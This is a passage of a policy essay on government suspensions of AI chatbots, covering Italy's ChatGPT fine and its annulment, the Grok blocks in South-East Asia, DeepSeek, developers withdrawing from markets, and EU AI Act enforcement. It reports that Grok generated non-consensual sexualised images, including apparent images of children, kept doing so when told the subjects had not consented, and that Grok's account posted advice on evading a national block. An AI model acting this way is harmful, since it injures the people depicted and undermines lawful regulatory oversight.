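The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. It found that the company had not reported the breach to it, had started training without first identifying a legal basis, and had told people too little about how it used their data. It also faulted OpenAI for lacking age checks and for not running an earlier information campaign as ordered. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to teach the public about ChatGPT and their rights, a penalty it had never used before (Garante, 2024). OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned.

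A judge suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it. Judge Damiana Colla did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one member state answers to that state's regulator in cases that cross borders. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. Ireland's regulator recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its main European office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after Italy's regulator, the Garante, sent OpenAI its charges and more than eight months before fining it.

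The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that had ended by then, and it sent Ireland only those it thought were continuing. Colla found no legal basis for this division. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together. The board held that a case moves to the new lead regulator if the company opens its office before the final decision. Colla added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the breaches in detail just to decide who had jurisdiction over them.

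*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that the court took the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it up. The conduct ended before OpenAI had any Irish office, so Ireland may have no power over it either. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open one a month before the first fine and defeat all of these investigations. Colla's rule is easier to apply, but the commentary seems right that the rule rewards a company for setting up an office once it is under investigation.

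OpenAI changed ChatGPT within four weeks of the emergency order, while the fine produced nothing in three years. Colla also listed exceptions to her rule, including Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national regulator take urgent provisional measures for up to three months. The Garante could therefore probably suspend ChatGPT again in an emergency, but it would need the European board's support to extend the suspension.

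### Grok: the images and the blocks

In late December 2025 X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok. Users replied to photographs of women and girls asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account published the results under the original post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated, from a sample, that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

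X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, calling the images a serious violation of human rights and dignity, as Nangoy reported in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January. Its regulator cited repeated misuse of Grok to make obscene and non-consensual images, including of minors, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). The regulator also hired lawyers to take X and xAI to court.

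On 14 January, after California's attorney general opened an investigation, X announced wider changes. Its safety team said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis or underwear wherever that was illegal, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Geoblocking switches a feature off for users in particular places, so a company can obey one country's law without changing the product elsewhere.

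The Philippines blocked Grok two days after that announcement. Its telecoms regulator shut off access nationwide within 24 hours of the government's request, according to the Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).

None of the three governments blocked X, so anyone with an account there could still use a version of Grok. The separate app and website also remained easy to reach. Grok's account on X posted advice on evading Malaysia's block by using a VPN or slightly changing a computer's network settings. The blocks inconvenienced casual users but probably did little to stop determined ones, who were the people making the images.

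### Grok: the terms of its return

xAI approached the Philippine authorities within days. It promised to disable the features people used to make deepfakes and to exclude pornography altogether. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) describes this as a change for the local market. The government announced the reversal on 21 January.

It is unclear whether anyone tested the fix to Grok. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the ban ended after several agencies carried out a technical assessment. The Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) places that assessment before the ban, which would mean officials took xAI's word that the problem was fixed.

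Malaysian officials met X's representatives on 21 January and restored access two days later, after X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place. The Sun Malaysia points out that the regulator did not name the safeguards.

Indonesia kept Grok suspended the longest. X wrote to the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, listing technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. The ministry let Grok back on 1 February under supervision. An official, Alexander Sabar, warned that the ministry would not hesitate to block the chatbot again if it found violations, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

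The warning was sensible. In early February Reuters reported that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such images, but that Reuters reporters could still get them from the chatbot, even after telling it that the people pictured had not consented. The governments had largely ended the public display of the images, and with it most of their reason to keep the block, without being sure that the chatbot itself had changed much.

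India got a similar result without blocking any service. Its IT ministry warned X and rejected the company's first reply as inadequate. By 11 January, government sources said X had accepted its mistake and blocked about 3,500 items (LexisNexis, *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws*, 2026).

### Why most suspensions were short

DeepSeek is the best comparison, because two regulators questioned the same company about the same product within weeks of each other. South Korea asked for a better privacy policy and an end to certain transfers, and the company agreed. Italy's Garante asked for information under a law that DeepSeek said did not apply to it, and the ban stayed in place. In the Grok cases, as in South Korea, the company could satisfy the governments by changing its product, and few people wanted to defend the disputed feature in public.

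But a demand that is easy to meet can still lead to a long suspension if the company strongly objects to it. X could have blocked nine Brazilian accounts in minutes, but it held out because Musk regarded the order as censorship. If a government blocked a chatbot because officials disliked its answers about an election or a war, the developer might resist for as long as X did.

Small local revenue explains much less, because in a small market both complying and leaving cost a company little. If OpenAI's complaint about the fine was accurate, it had earned roughly €0.8 million in Italy, so four weeks offline probably cost it a few hundred thousand euros at most. The lawyers and engineers who worked on the return may well have cost more. Italian revenue alone gave OpenAI little reason to hurry back, yet it opened talks with the Garante within days. It was probably thinking about the rest of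 Europe, where regulators in several countries were opening their own investigations and the European board set up a task force on ChatGPT that April. DeepSeek's app was free, so it lost no Italian subscriptions by staying away.

Suspending a chatbot does not cut its users off from one another. Italians lost a tool and some saved conversations when ChatGPT was suspended, but not an audience, as Brazilians did when X was blocked. This difference ought to make suspensions longer, not shorter as people also suppose, because users with less to lose put less pressure on the government to relent. Italy's ban on DeepSeek, which has caused little public protest, fits this better than the short suspensions do. Companion chatbots are an exception, because people who have spent months confiding in one do not see another as a replacement.

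Users of suspended chatbots had good alternatives. In April 2023 Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and by 2026 Filipinos without Grok could quickly switch to ChatGPT or Gemini. Under the equal-split rule, a good substitute should help the state get better terms. It also puts pressure on the company, which may not win back users who switch. These two effects can't be separated in the available cases because good rivals existed in all of them.

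Part of the explanation is legal. The Garante's order against ChatGPT was a provisional measure, and the South-East Asian governments also called their blocks temporary. But temporary measures can last for months. On 2 February 2023 the Garante stopped Replika, an American companion chatbot, from using Italians' data after journalists' tests had shown how it behaved with children (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). It did not suspend that order until 22 June, more than four months later.

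### What a handful of cases can't settle

The seven chatbot cases in the table involve only three companies. The three South-East Asian blocks were not independent, since they concerned the same images in the same month. xAI was also responding to officials in California, London, Brussels and Delhi. X had already changed Grok when the Philippines blocked it, so the block may have added only a written promise, and counting it as a quick success for the Philippines would overstate its effect.

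No developer has yet refused on principle to change a popular chatbot while a government held firm, so no chatbot suspension closely matches X's dispute with Brazil. DeepSeek refused, but it had never set up operations in Italy. The suspensions also came before most businesses depended on these models, or affected a chatbot that few businesses used. Programmers in Milan lost two days of normal output during the 2023 suspension. If a government blocked Claude today, companies whose software calls the model thousands of times an hour would complain much more, and the government would find them harder to ignore than people who used a chatbot to make pictures.

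Grok blurs the comparison further because it is part of X. Without the social network the images would have been private files, and the harm came largely from publishing them under the victims' own posts. Regulators often negotiated with X and used the laws they apply to platforms. India's ministry could threaten X's legal protection from liability for what users post. On 26 January the EU opened an investigation of Grok's deployment on X under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Musk also had more at stake than a chatbot, because each government could have gone on to block X. Grok's quick return is therefore better evidence about X than about how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave.

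Finally, governments suspend chatbots when quieter pressure fails, and that pressure leaves few traces. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta went ahead almost a year later with better notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article counts both cases as successes. Neither interrupted anyone's use of a chatbot, so a list of suspensions leaves them out.

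### Developers that leave or stay away

Companies can also cut off a country. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, where the government blocks it and requires providers of public chatbots to go through a security review. Chinese programmers could still connect their software to OpenAI's models until July 2024, when the company began blocking that traffic. Alibaba and Zhipu immediately offered free usage to customers who moved to their models.

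Anthropic went further in September 2025. It barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the company operates. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary therefore lost access along with its parent, much as it would under the American chip rules. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic cited national security and the risk that Chinese firms would use Claude to improve competing models.

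Neither company was seeking concessions from Beijing. A platform that withdraws a service during a dispute, as Meta did with news in Canada, hopes the government will want it back. The Chinese government has given no sign of wanting Claude back, and Chinese developers gained the customers. The nearest platform precedent is Google, which stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010 and moved it to Hong Kong. Baidu took most of the users, and the censorship rules stayed in place.

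Leaving also removes any leverage the two sides had over each other. China can't threaten the local revenue or staff of a developer that has none, and the developer has no service left to withdraw. The exclusion is also incomplete if Anthropic is right that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get access.

AI developers have mostly launched their products late in the European Union. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after the Irish regulator complained that it lacked information about the product. Anthropic opened its Claude website to Americans and Britons in July 2023 and to EU residents in May 2024. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in Europe until nearly three months later.

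Meta instead relied on its licence. In July 2024 it said it would not release its coming models that handle images as well as text in the EU, and it blamed unpredictable regulation. When it published the weights that September, the licence withheld permission from people and companies based there. The files were still easy to get in the EU, but a large company based there would have been reckless to build a product on them.

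Delaying a product's European launch gives the developer little leverage. Europeans who never had the product don't complain as loudly as Australians did when Facebook removed their news, and a minister can dismiss the threat as a matter of a few months. But industry lobbyists can point to products that Europeans can't have, which may slowly influence legislation. OpenAI dropped an open threat to leave the EU after two days. In May 2023 Altman said that the company might stop operating there if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, and after European officials reacted angrily he said that it had no plans to leave.

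Delayed launches let regulators raise concerns before the public starts using a chatbot. Google answered the Irish regulator's questions before releasing Bard in Europe, so the regulator didn't have to suspend a service people were already using. OpenAI didn't give the Garante that chance before launching ChatGPT in November 2022. As more developers settle their differences with the Irish regulator before a launch, suspensions like Italy's should become rarer in the EU, without any European regulator becoming weaker.

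### The Commission's power over models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include those made by frontier developers. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so, it can demand documents, test the model and hold a formal dialogue with the developer.

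The act's term for such a measure is a "request", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly sales of $46 billion, which was Anthropic's annualised rate in the second quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

By early December 2026, four months after the power to restrict a model took effect, there was no publicly known use of it. An evaluation takes time, and developers have a strong incentive to settle during the dialogue, as OpenAI did with the Garante. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the Commission's code of practice in 2025, which gives them an agreed way to show that they comply, but Meta refused to sign. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the rules.

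The Commission's power differs from Italy's in scale. A developer could treat the loss of Italy in 2023 as a minor expense, but losing all 27 member states would remove a large share of its foreign sales and leave it no more lenient regulator in a neighbouring European country to appeal to. The Commission would also face more disruption at home, because businesses in every member state would lose the model on the same day. It would have to expect the American government to side with the developer, as it sided with Apple when Britain asked for access to users' backups.

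Article 93 gives the Commission no authority over internet providers. OpenAI or Google would almost certainly carry out a restriction themselves, since they have European offices, customers and money to protect. A developer with none of these could ignore the request and the fine, as DeepSeek has so far ignored the Garante, and its website would probably remain accessible in Italy.
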